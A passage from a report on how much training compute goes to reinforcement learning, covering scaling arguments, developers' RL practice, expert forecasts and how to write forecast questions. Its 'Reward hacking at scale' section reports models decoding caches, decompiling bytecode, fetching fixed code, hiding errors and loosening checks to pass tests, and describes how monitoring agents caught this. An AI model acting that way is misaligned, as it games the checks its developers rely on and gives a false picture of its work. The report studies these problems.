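(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

If r is the ratio of RL compute to the rest of training compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 1.09 when r is 0.01, 1.8 when r is 0.1 and 5.5 when r is 1. The large early gains from RL therefore added little to total compute, but gains past the crossover at r = 1 require much larger increases. In November 2025 Ord expected another 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further scaling would be expensive.

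Ord also offers an "educated guess" about pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and a similar improvement from RL alone might take a million times more RL compute. On these numbers, RL needs six tenfold increases for every two in pretraining, so its slope is a third of pretraining's, and the formula for the best split gives RL a share of 25%. The 25% figure is the author's calculation from rough inputs, and its closeness to the chess result is probably a coincidence. But even Ord's pessimistic numbers imply that a developer should use far more RL than the first reasoning models had.

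The same formula can be used to infer the relative value of RL from how developers split their compute. Beam's developers used about twice as many GPU-hours for RL as for pretraining. That split would be best if a tenfold increase in RL were worth about twice as much to them as a tenfold increase in pretraining, which is six times the relative value that Ord's numbers imply. They may also have wanted a small model that is cheap to run, which is a reason to spend on RL instead of on a larger base model.

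### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more inference is often more efficient than more RL, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high running costs will last.

Epoch AI's first objection is that Ord read slopes from a handful of points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The November version of Ord's paper includes a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which partly addresses this, but the points are still few and all come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

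The other objection to the figure is that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling RL's slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute it needs, so RL would need 100 times the compute, instead of 10,000 times, to match a 100-fold increase in inference. The best split would change less than this exchange rate, with RL's share rising from 25% to 40% on Ord's guess about pretraining. Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison comes from runs much smaller than o1's or o3's, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's slope improved by as much.

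Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that costs may fall more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, because small distilled models do especially well on benchmarks.

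Ord's argument about cost holds up, since it is mostly arithmetic, but the exchange rate should get little weight in a forecast. It comes from 2024 and early 2025, when RL was such a small part of training that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. It also doesn't apply to tasks that a model fails no matter how long it reasons, and Epoch AI notes that RL makes some of these possible. Falling token prices help users more than they improve the exchange rate, although cheaper generation should also make rollouts cheaper.

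*MiMo-V2.6* provides some newer evidence for Ord's view. As Xiaomi's two models improved during RL, they generally used more tokens per task. Some of the improvement therefore requires extra compute every time someone uses the model.

### How little a long rollout teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord makes a separate argument based on how much information each training signal carries. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. In pretraining, every token carries information, which Ord estimates at about 3 bits on average for most of the run.

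| Type of training | Tokens per reward | Information per token | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | n/a | about 3 bits | |
| RL on long reasoning | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times less |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1 million | at most 0.000001 bits | 3 million times less |

In RL, a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% it carries 0.08. RL is therefore especially slow at making a fairly reliable model very reliable.

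Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the information in pretraining text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, but whether an attempt succeeded is almost always worth knowing. Graders can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit.

If RL always needed 30,000 times more compute per bit, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale but keep its slope. The best split depends on slopes, so it wouldn't change. The disadvantage grows only if rollouts keep getting longer, which happens as developers train agents for longer jobs.

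Ord suspects that the drawback of RL will be a lack of breadth. Pretraining on text about many subjects improves skills nobody was aiming for, while RL mostly improves the skills it rewards. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

The 2026 evidence on how broadly RL's benefits extend is limited. Xiaomi trained its coding agent in four versions of the software that connects a model to its tools, then tested it in three others. Its average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. This shows transfer between different ways of doing the same job, but it doesn't show that RL on coding makes a model better at legal advice or history. If RL's benefits stay narrow, a developer of a general assistant should want a lower RL share than a company like Cursor, which sells a coding tool.

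### Finding enough good tasks

The S-curve flattens partly because a model runs out of problems it can learn from. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide RL compute between more attempts per problem and more updates. With more compute, it was better to make more attempts at each problem, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried up to 2,048. Cheng and colleagues argue that we should expect such a limit with a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, much as enlarging a network eventually stops helping without more data.

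Cursor ran into the same limit when Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems. It selected and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's existing tests provide the reward.

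Xiaomi drew coding tasks from proposed changes on GitHub, its own employees' requests, detailed specifications and existing source code, and put much of the effort into checking the tasks. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and a second agent looked for correct solutions that had failed the tests and wrong ones that had passed. For tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to remove any that gave inconsistent results.

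Software can therefore generate coding tasks in large numbers, and the shortage is now of tasks that are both hard and correctly graded. Coding is the easiest field in which to generate tasks. To train agents for other professional work, Xiaomi also built thousands of environments using imitation office software filled with consistent documents. Building such environments is much harder for work whose results take months to appear.

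### Crediting the right step

GRPO assigns a single advantage to each rollout. This is a minor problem when the model is solving a short math problem, but an agent's rollout can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor addresses this by inserting a hint, as described earlier.

Xiaomi uses a simpler rule for errors that software can detect, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The tokens in the faulty call get no reinforcement if the rollout succeeded, and a larger penalty than the other tokens if it failed. The algorithm then adjusts the other tokens' advantages to keep the total reward and penalty about the same.

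Both methods help with local mistakes that someone can recognise, but neither identifies when an agent chose a poor design that caused trouble three hours later. Cursor also doesn't report the gain from its hints separately from the model's other improvements. The difficulty of long-range credit assignment remains a good reason to expect lower returns as tasks get longer.

### Reward hacking at scale

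More RL compute also gives a model more chances to find loopholes. Composer 2.5 was supposed to rebuild deleted features from scratch. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the file format to recover a deleted function's signature. In a second case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents. The model's skill made the problem worse, because a weaker model couldn't have decoded the cache.

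Xiaomi's models found simpler shortcuts. When asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, one model installed a newer release and read the fix in its source code. Others downloaded corrected files or looked up the original bug discussion.

Xiaomi cut off network access, deleted later versions from the project history and cleared caches. It then had a "hack agent" attack each environment, fixed what the agent found and repeated this until the agent found nothing more. During training, a grader set the reward to zero for any rollout it confirmed as a hack. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout.

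This is encouraging, but 2% of the 25,000 rollouts in each step is still up to 500. The figure also leaves out any hacks that the grader missed, and those are the ones that RL reinforces. Some bad behaviour isn't clearly a hack. In a comparison run without Xiaomi's detailed grading, the model increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and added code for situations that might never arise, which made it more likely to pass the tests. The defences seem good enough to let developers keep expanding RL on code, though monitoring will take increasing effort. They give less assurance about how the resulting models will behave in settings where nobody has searched for loopholes first.

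### Tasks that are hard to check

A set of unit tests can't distinguish elegant code from clumsy code that happens to work. Xiaomi's solution is to have a grading agent compare all the attempts at a task and shift credit towards the better ones. Take a group of four in which two attempts pass. Subtracting the average reward gives advantages of +0.5 for each pass and −0.5 for each failure. If the grader gives one passing solution a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5, the advantages become

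0.5 × 1 × 4/3 ≈ 0.67 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 4/3 ≈ 0.33

The factor of 4/3 keeps the total at 1, so the better solution gets twice as much reinforcement and the failures are unaffected. In a small comparison, the run with this grading kept improving through step 52, while the run without it had difficulty improving further and its attempts quickly grew longer.

Xiaomi grades web pages and other visual designs, which have no single right answer, using a checklist of basic requirements and side-by-side comparisons of the finished designs. Scores on its visual benchmark rose during RL, but the benchmark is Xiaomi's own, so the result is weaker evidence than a gain on an outside test or in the judgement of paying customers.

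Better grading also uses compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed RL budget for small models learning mathematics. With rewards from simple rules, training reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updating the model. When a separate model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, because the grader used part of the budget. The best runs for each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 outside test questions, a difference within sampling error. The experiment therefore gives little reason to use elaborate graders where a simple check works. Their value has to come from tasks with no simple check, where there is still little evidence.

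### What would make the share fall

A revival of pretraining is the most likely cause of a fall in RL's share. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for pretraining and 2 for RL, then uses 10 to pretrain a new base model and 8 for RL on it. RL compute has quadrupled, but its share of the two stages has dropped from 67% to 44%. Cursor's planned larger model could have this effect. Developers have good reasons to build stronger base models, because research shows that they raise the performance RL can reach, make performance improve faster as RL compute grows, and improve skills that RL doesn't.

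For the same reasons, the fall might not last. A better base model makes more RL worthwhile, and a company can reuse the base for several models. RL's share may therefore drop with each new generation of base models and rise again in between. A forecaster who asks about a single date could pick either a low or a high point.

More efficient RL would not necessarily reduce its share of compute. If a new algorithm gets every result with half the compute, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute stays the same, and so does the best split. However, a developer close to the performance ceiling would reach the plateau sooner and have better uses for the saved compute, unless it could find harder tasks.

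Other training methods could also replace some RL. If on-policy distillation lets one expensive RL run serve many models, total RL compute could fall even though every model still depends on RL. Better SFT examples would have a similar effect. In Patel and colleagues' equations, cleaner labels shift the best split away from RL.

If a limited supply makes hard, well-graded tasks more expensive while chips get cheaper, developers will put more of their RL budget into environments and less into rollouts. RL's share of compute could then fall while its share of spending rises. If reward hacking grows faster than the ability to detect it, developers will also have to end runs before performance levels off.

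## What experts have predicted and how to use their views

Scaling studies give conflicting answers about how much compute should go to RL, so forecasters may also want to know what experienced researchers expect. Many have made confident predictions about RL, but these are hard to compare because one researcher may be talking about how much information a training method provides and another about how many chips it uses. Several also run companies that will do well only if their predictions are right.

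### LeCun's cake

In 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). In his 2019 slides, LeCun replaced unsupervised learning with self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts part of its data from the rest. Language models are pretrained this way, so the comparison described the next few years well.

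The layers stood for amounts of information. In slides from January 2017, LeCun (2017) put RL at a few bits for some samples, supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and unsupervised learning at millions of bits per sample, though he called the last of these unreliable. He wrote that this was "Not a jab at RL", which his own laboratory used.

RL for Reflection AI's Beam took about twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining but provided far less information. With pass-or-fail rewards, the roughly 80 million rollouts in its main RL jobs provided at most 80 million bits. At Toby Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, its pretraining text provided about 71 trillion bits, roughly 900,000 times as many. Partial credit would narrow that gap but not come close to closing it. RL can therefore be a cherry in LeCun's sense and still use most of the compute, partly because a model that learns little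 from each attempt needs many attempts.

LeCun now favors *world models*, which learn how the physical world behaves, and his startup, AMI, builds them. In July 2026 he argued that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September he told the computer-vision conference ECCV that researchers should stop working on language models, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. LeCun's world models ignore details that nobody could predict, such as whether someone is about to walk into a camera's view. They predict the rest in an abstract form and use those predictions to plan actions.

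His best argument is that people learn from far less experience than machines do. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but companies with billions of hours of recorded driving still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun aims this mainly at imitation learning, but the same objection applies to RL, which takes millions of attempts. If he is right, a third method could partly displace both pretraining on text and RL. The RL ratio might then stay above 1 while RL's share of all AI training fell.

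### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award with Andrew Barto, expect the opposite of what LeCun's cake analogy implies. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Crouse (2025) describes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book, they argue that progress from human data alone is slowing and that the most valuable discoveries aren't in that data yet. A system that learns by acting generates better data as it improves. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their prediction that experience will become "the dominant medium of improvement" and eventually far exceed the amount of human data used today.

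This is a claim about data, so a forecaster can test it by counting tokens. Beam probably trained on 4 to 9.5 trillion tokens of rollouts during RL, 17% to 40% as many as in its pretraining text. By this measure, Beam still trained on more human data than RL data, even though it is well past the crossover in GPU-hours.

Sutton doesn't think language models are the right place to start. He argued in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, that these models learn what a person would say but not what will happen as a result, and that without a goal they can't tell a better answer from a worse one. Patel objected that RL now gives them goals, such as solving an Olympiad problem. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the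 world from experience.

Patel suggested that people who favour language models agree with Sutton that most future compute will go to learning from experience, but want to begin with a pretrained model. Sutton accepted that this could work in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those whose methods scale. DeepMind's Go programs support his view, since AlphaGo began with human games and its stronger successor AlphaZero used none. But Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, which most work lacks.

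Matt Riemer of IBM gives the best reason to disagree with Sutton. He told Brodsky that RL used to lack the understanding of the world needed to explore sensibly, and that language models can supply it. The evidence so far favours Riemer, since Khatri and colleagues got more from RL when they started with a stronger base model. But it doesn't rule out that a system built on Sutton's plan would eventually do better.

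Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder also argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. This argument counts against most current RL for language models, which takes place in artificial environments and ends before release. A forecaster who counted Sutton simply as a supporter of RL would miss this objection to how it is mostly done now.

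### Researchers who train language models

People who train language models mostly say RL's rise has already happened. Lambert says big RL runs now use more than 10,000 chips for weeks and about a million environments. In a November 2026 talk, Lambert also explained why outsiders underestimate the compute involved. For example, long rollouts take up a lot of memory, and OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, which adds about 20% overhead to the monitored inference.

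In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) spoke to three researchers who work on training. Charlie O'Neill, of the model-serving company Baseten, called the transformer plus RL "basically the current recipe". He argued that RL provided a new curve of improvement after pretraining ran into diminishing returns. He said RL will have diminishing returns too, and he wasn't sure that current systems could discover what has to come next.

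The Chinese report *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张) covers experts' explanations of why RL has worked better than most people expected a year earlier. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, gave much of the credit to mid-training, which he said takes a model about 80% of the way to its final RL checkpoint. He also argued that LeCun's point about how little information RL provides can count in RL's favor. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match every token of an example, including many that don't matter. RL provides only whether the answer was right, and that one bit can be more useful than thousands of noisy ones.

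O'Neill pointed out that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90% during training. Across dozens of tasks, such jumps average out to look like steady progress. If so, that steady appearance depends on developers continuing to find tasks that the model is just about to learn.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models trained with RL write less varied fiction and return to the same themes and character names. He also recalled that in OpenAI's early days some people doubted next-token prediction could produce intelligence, because they thought the important part of the signal would be lost in the noise. 张 quotes him as saying that the method simply turned out to work. Good researchers have therefore been wrong when they relied on arguments about the amount or quality of information, and such arguments deserve less weight in a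 forecast than measured results.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, expects new ideas to matter more than larger runs. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted an age of research from 2026, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Lambert says post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three, but developers also ran RL on a much larger scale. The new ideas could be better ways of doing RL, so Sutskever's prediction doesn't imply that RL's share will fall.

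### What each prediction would mean in numbers

Many of these views are compatible if each is judged by its own measure. The table also includes a claim from Radical Talks' *Reinforcement Learning's Renaissance*, in which Aaron Rosenberg of the investment firm Radical Ventures says many people believe spending on RL will soon far exceed spending on pretraining. The thresholds are this report's, because few of the experts gave any.

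| Prediction or claim | Measurable version | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016: RL is the cherry | RL provides less than 1% as many bits of feedback as pretraining | True of Beam |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025: experience will dwarf human data | A leading model trains on ten times as many tokens of its own experience as of human text | Beam's figure is 0.17 to 0.40 times |
| Rosenberg: RL spending will dwarf pretraining | A leading model has an RL ratio of at least 10 in dollars | The highest known ratio is about 4, in GPU-hours |
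| Lambert, December 2026: RL uses more compute than pretraining | Most new leading models have an RL ratio above 1 in GPU-hours | True of Beam and probably Inkling 2 Small; unknown for most others |
| Lambert, November 2026: post-training takes most of a frontier lab's compute | Post-training exceeds 50% of all the lab's compute | 55% for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
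| Sutton, 2025: language models are the wrong start | A system that never trained on human text beats leading language models at a wide range of work | Leading systems still start from text |

Lambert's two claims look alike, but only the November one depends on how much compute goes to serving customers.

The answer can also depend on the threshold. A ratio of 4 might be enough for someone who takes "dwarf" to mean several times as much. Forecasters should ask the expert which threshold they meant or, if they can't, report results for more than one.

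Some disputes are only about which methods count as RL. In an interview with Lambert, the AI researcher Finbarr Timbers said that RLHF is great but not "true reinforcement learning". Lambert thought it odd that the environment in RLHF is a reward model the developer controls. The two could agree on every detail of how a company trained its model and still report different RL shares.

An expert may also have only one field in mind. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robotics to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and RL in simulation afterwards. If Vedder is right, RL's share in robotics could be low now for the same reason it was low in language models in 2022. Forecasters would need to specify whether "AI" includes robotics.

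### Disagreements about facts

Better definitions won't fully settle the disagreement between Sutton and Riemer, because they make different predictions about what happens when a system starts without human text. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton's Oak Lab may eventually provide evidence, but a failure would be hard to interpret because a small company could fail for lack of money or chips.

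Researchers also disagree about whether skills learned in artificial environments carry over to real work. Millidge thinks it possible but unlikely that models will keep mastering every benchmark without becoming generally capable. Millidge also told Patel that RL already generalises in practice. Sutton's view of simulators implies much tighter limits on what carries over. Xiaomi's results with unfamiliar tools don't settle the question, because the job stayed the same. A better test would train agents on one profession's tasks and measure their performance on paid work in another.

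How widely skills learned through RL transfer affects RL's future share. If they transfer widely, developers can keep using their existing environments, and more RL compute will improve the whole model. If they don't, each new kind of work needs its own environments and RL runs. That could also raise RL's share, as long as customers will pay for the results, so poor generalisation doesn't necessarily mean RL will decline.

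Another factual question is how long developers can keep improving one base model. Millidge said that training eventually saturates, which is why companies pretrain a new one. O'Neill added that RL changes the weights only slightly, so it preserves a model's general abilities but adds little new knowledge. Both remarks in 张 suggest that pretraining will keep a substantial share of compute, and that a ceiling below 100% is more realistic for RL's S-curve.

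LeCun asked the ECCV audience why imitating huge datasets is still the only way to train agents, according to an edited translation published by 雷峰网. While this was an exaggeration if he meant robots, it was wrong if he meant agents in general, because Beam, MiMo-V2.6 and Cursor's Composer all learned agent tasks through large RL runs.

### Who gains from a prediction

Investors have backed several of these positions. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. LeCun raised a reported $1 billion for world models, and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion. Ross Taylor, who now runs a company that builds agents with RL, told Radical Talks that LeCun's cake analogy, in which RL is only the cherry on top, was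 accurate until 2023. The article suggests that a cherry cake may be the right image today.

These interests don't make the predictions false. Sutton had spent decades on RL before founding a company, and Silver presumably chose to build a business around RL because he believed in it. But they do reduce how much we learn from hearing the prediction again. Suppose the founder of an RL company would publicly predict RL's success with probability 95% if it were going to succeed and 90% if it weren't. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to

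0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

A remark that goes against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the same founder would admit to a serious limit of RL with probability 30% if the limit were real and 5% if it weren't. A listener who thought the limit was 50% likely to be real should then raise that to about 86%. The probabilities are invented, but they show why Schulman's comment about RL and variety deserves attention. His company had strong reasons to praise RL, and two months later it released a model whose improvement it attributed partly to a large RL run. Sutton's criticism of RL on language models is a weaker example, because he now has a rival approach to promote.

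The reasons and numbers behind a prediction can be useful even when the prediction isn't. Scale AI, for example, was at least describing its own workload, which it can observe. Forecasters should also avoid counting the same opinion several times. Silver was Sutton's student and co-wrote the essay with him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

A survey of many researchers would give founders less influence, but its wording would matter just as much. Asking whether "current approaches" will produce human-level AI would not measure RL's share, because current approaches combine pretraining and RL. It would be more useful to ask what percentage of training compute leading developers will use for RL in a given year. Even then, most respondents would be guessing about the largest companies, and those who know the figures may not be free to share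 them.

### How older predictions turned out

In 2022 Martha White, an RL researcher at the Canadian institute Amii, called RL the next big thing in AI. According to Amii's summary, White argued that useful AI would have to support people by adapting to them and complementing their skills, and that RL is suited to both. RL has since become central to the leading systems, but mostly because it improved reasoning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF fits White's account better because it made chatbots more helpful, but it trained one model for everyone. Systems that keep learning from their users, like Cursor's, are still rare.

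Dean Ball was closer on timing. In the summer of 2024, he argued in the essay *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (Ball, 2024) that RL was disproving critics who called language models glorified autocomplete, and that breakthroughs could follow. OpenAI released o1 that September. But anyone who had taken the title literally and forecast a collapse in pretraining would have been wrong. More than two years later, developers still pretrain models to predict trillions of tokens, then apply RL to them.

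Riemer's prediction also did well. He told Brodsky soon after Barto received the Turing Award in 2025 that he expected RL to become more prominent as developers built agents that use browsers and other tools. By 2026, agent tasks made up much of the largest RL runs.

All three predictions were right about the direction, but none gave a date, a quantity or a probability, so they can't show whether experts' probabilities are reliable. White's prediction would count as correct if measured by compute but wrong if measured by papers, since RL's share of ICLR papers fell between 2024 and 2026. People also remember these predictions because RL later succeeded, so a fair test would include everyone who expected RL to take over after AlphaGo in 2016. They would have waited about eight years, while language models became the centre of the field using only a little RL.

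## Writing, answering and resolving a set of forecast questions

To score a prediction like White's or Ball's, someone first has to turn it into a question with only one correct answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test from Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the forecasting group Good Judgment Project. Under this test, a question is too vague if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future still wouldn't know whether to answer yes or no.

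"Will RL be the dominant paradigm in AI by the end of 2028?" fails the test, but so do many questions that sound precise. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. When the bet came due, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it.

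### The parts of a question

A usable question settles nine things in advance. The examples come from a question about ICLR, the machine-learning conference, drafted in full below.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What to measure, and in what unit | A share of papers, in percent |
| Numerator | Which cases count as RL | Papers whose authors chose RL as the primary area |
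| Denominator | The total to divide by | All submissions, including withdrawn ones |
| Population | Which papers, models or companies are eligible | The main track of ICLR 2028 |
| Threshold | The value that makes the answer Yes | At least 9.0%, without rounding |
| Date | When to read the source | June 30, 2028, 12:00 UTC |
| Source | Where the number comes from | OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's submissions |
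| Fallback | What to use if the source changes or disappears | The keywords that authors supply |
| Missing data | What happens if there is no number at all | Annul the question, so that nobody gets a score |

Question writers tend to neglect the fallback and the rule for missing data. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions, and an expert forecaster checked 100 of them by hand. Three of the 100 needed annulling for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped one source, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the required figure. Bosse and colleagues estimate their annulment rate at about 4%, compared with about 8% for Metaculus. Questions about RL compute will probably be annulled more often, because companies have no duty to publish the figures.

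The writer also has to decide whether the question is about the truth or about what a source will report. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* assumes it is about the truth unless its author says otherwise. A question based on SemiAnalysis's compute shares should depart from that default and ask explicitly what SemiAnalysis will estimate, because outsiders can't check the shares.

### Why several questions work better than one

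Precise wording narrows a question to something few people care about for its own sake, such as whether 9% of ICLR submissions are about RL. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe this as a gap between what we can measure and what we want to measure. They ran Foretell, a forecasting project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and tried to narrow the gap with clusters of short-term questions, an idea they adapted from Tetlock.

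Page and colleagues start with a broad scenario, break it into trends that would lead to it, and find measurable quantities for each trend. For rising tension between the United States and China, they used trade, visas for Chinese applicants, American public opinion and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Forecasters then predict each quantity, and Page and colleagues compare the forecast with a projection from past data.

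They put dollars and visas on one scale by dividing the gap between forecast and projection by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. Forecasters expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure from trend was 0.9. The other three quantities scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6 across all four. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

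RL's dominance can similarly be split into research attention, training compute and use. Answers to questions about these three are most informative when they differ. If RL passes pretraining in compute while its share of papers stays low, developers have turned to RL faster than academic researchers have. If agents take most of the spending while RL compute stays below pretraining compute, demand for agents has grown without RL overtaking pretraining. Averaging the answers into a "dominance index" would be a mistake. Page and colleagues decline to compute a single score for each scenario because, with so few quantities, it would magnify errors in how they chose and weighted them.

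There is some direct evidence that breaking up a question helps. Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write and forecast three to five subquestions before answering each of 500 of their questions. The average error, on the Brier scale explained below, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of that gain may have come from the extra research, part of which took place two days later.

A cluster also needs questions whose answers would change someone's mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled generalist forecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. They then measured how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction. The ICLR question is the least informative of the three below for anyone interested in compute, but it is easy to ask and very likely to resolve.

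### RL's share of ICLR papers

A first draft of a question might be "Will RL account for at least 10% of papers at ICLR 2028?" The same question about ICLR 2026 could have resolved either yes or no, depending on which papers were counted and how. root classified submissions by primary area and found that RL accounted for 6.6%. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counted each poster under every topic it covered and found RL or RLHF in 920 of 5,410 posters, or 17.0%.

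The question therefore has to specify whether RL papers are counted by primary area or by keyword. Primary areas miss some RL papers, but keywords may include papers that don't train a model by RL. In a dataset of ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, two papers on spotting anomalies in video have "Reinforcement Learning" as a keyword and computer vision as their primary area. One of them also has the keyword "Tuning-free", so it may not train a model by RL.

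The numerator and denominator have to come from the same list of papers. Paper Copilot counts 19,809 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which authors withdrew 5,096 and the organisers rejected 903 without full review. Dividing root's 1,291 RL submissions by only the 13,795 papers that were accepted or rejected after review would inflate the RL share to 9.4%, because the 1,291 include withdrawn papers. ICLR keeps every submission public, so both counts can cover the full list, but Paper Copilot shows only 251 rejected papers for NeurIPS 2025.

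If the threshold is 9%, forecasters are predicting whether RL will return to roughly its 2024 share. The question still needs a rounding rule, because 654 of 7,304 submissions is 8.95%.

New ICLR rules could also change RL's share of submissions even if research stays the same. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one submission where none of the authors is qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of 2026 submissions had no qualified author. If all of those had disappeared and none had been about RL, RL's share would have risen from 6.6% to 8.2%, still below the threshold.

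A change in the list of areas could do more. The ICLR call for 2027 has a heading for RL but none for foundation models, which took 20% of submissions in 2026. The call describes its list as non-exhaustive, so the submission form may still have one. If it doesn't, and one in eight of those authors chooses RL instead, RL's share will reach 9.1%. The repaired question guards against this:

> Will at least 9.0% of main-track submissions to ICLR 2028 have reinforcement learning as their primary area? The percentage is based on every main-track submission listed on OpenReview at 12:00 UTC on June 30, 2028, including rejected, withdrawn and desk-rejected ones. If ICLR divides reinforcement learning into several areas, they are added together. The percentage is not rounded. If the submission form lacks separate areas for reinforcement learning and for foundation or language models, the question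 instead counts submissions with the exact author keyword "reinforcement learning", ignoring capitalization, and uses a threshold of 8.3%. If OpenReview shows neither primary areas nor author keywords for at least 95% of submissions by December 31, 2028, the question is annulled.

The 8.3% comes from applying the same proportional rise to the 2026 keyword share of 6.1%. With this wording, the question clearly resolves No for ICLR 2026. It would have been resolved from the same kind of list for ICLR 2025, since *InnoEval* (2026), a paper on judging research ideas, shows separate areas for RL and foundation models that year. ICLR plans to announce its 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026, so a question writer can soon test the wording again.

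To reach 9%, RL's share would have to grow by about 17% a year from 2026. Khanbayov and Kurban found that RL papers grew steadily at five conferences, so No is more likely. But papers on language models grew more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, so a forecaster should assign some probability to a sudden jump in RL's share.

### The RL ratio of open-weight models

The obvious draft question is "Among open-weight models released in 2028 that disclose an RL ratio, will the median be above 1?" The same question is easy to resolve for models from 2025, because DeepSeek-R1's ratio is 0.05 and Olmo 3's is at most 0.16, but not for models from 2026. The table treats all five models with a known or estimated ratio as open-weight.

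| Rule for including 2026 models | Ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit, with outside estimates | 0.02, 0.10, 0.17, 2.2, about 4 | 0.17 |
| GPU-hours, with outside estimates | 0.02, 2.2, about 4 | 2.2 |
| GPU-hours, from developers' own figures | 0.02, 2.2 | 1.1 |
| The same, with Lambert's lower bound for Beam | 0.02, 1.7 | 0.9 |

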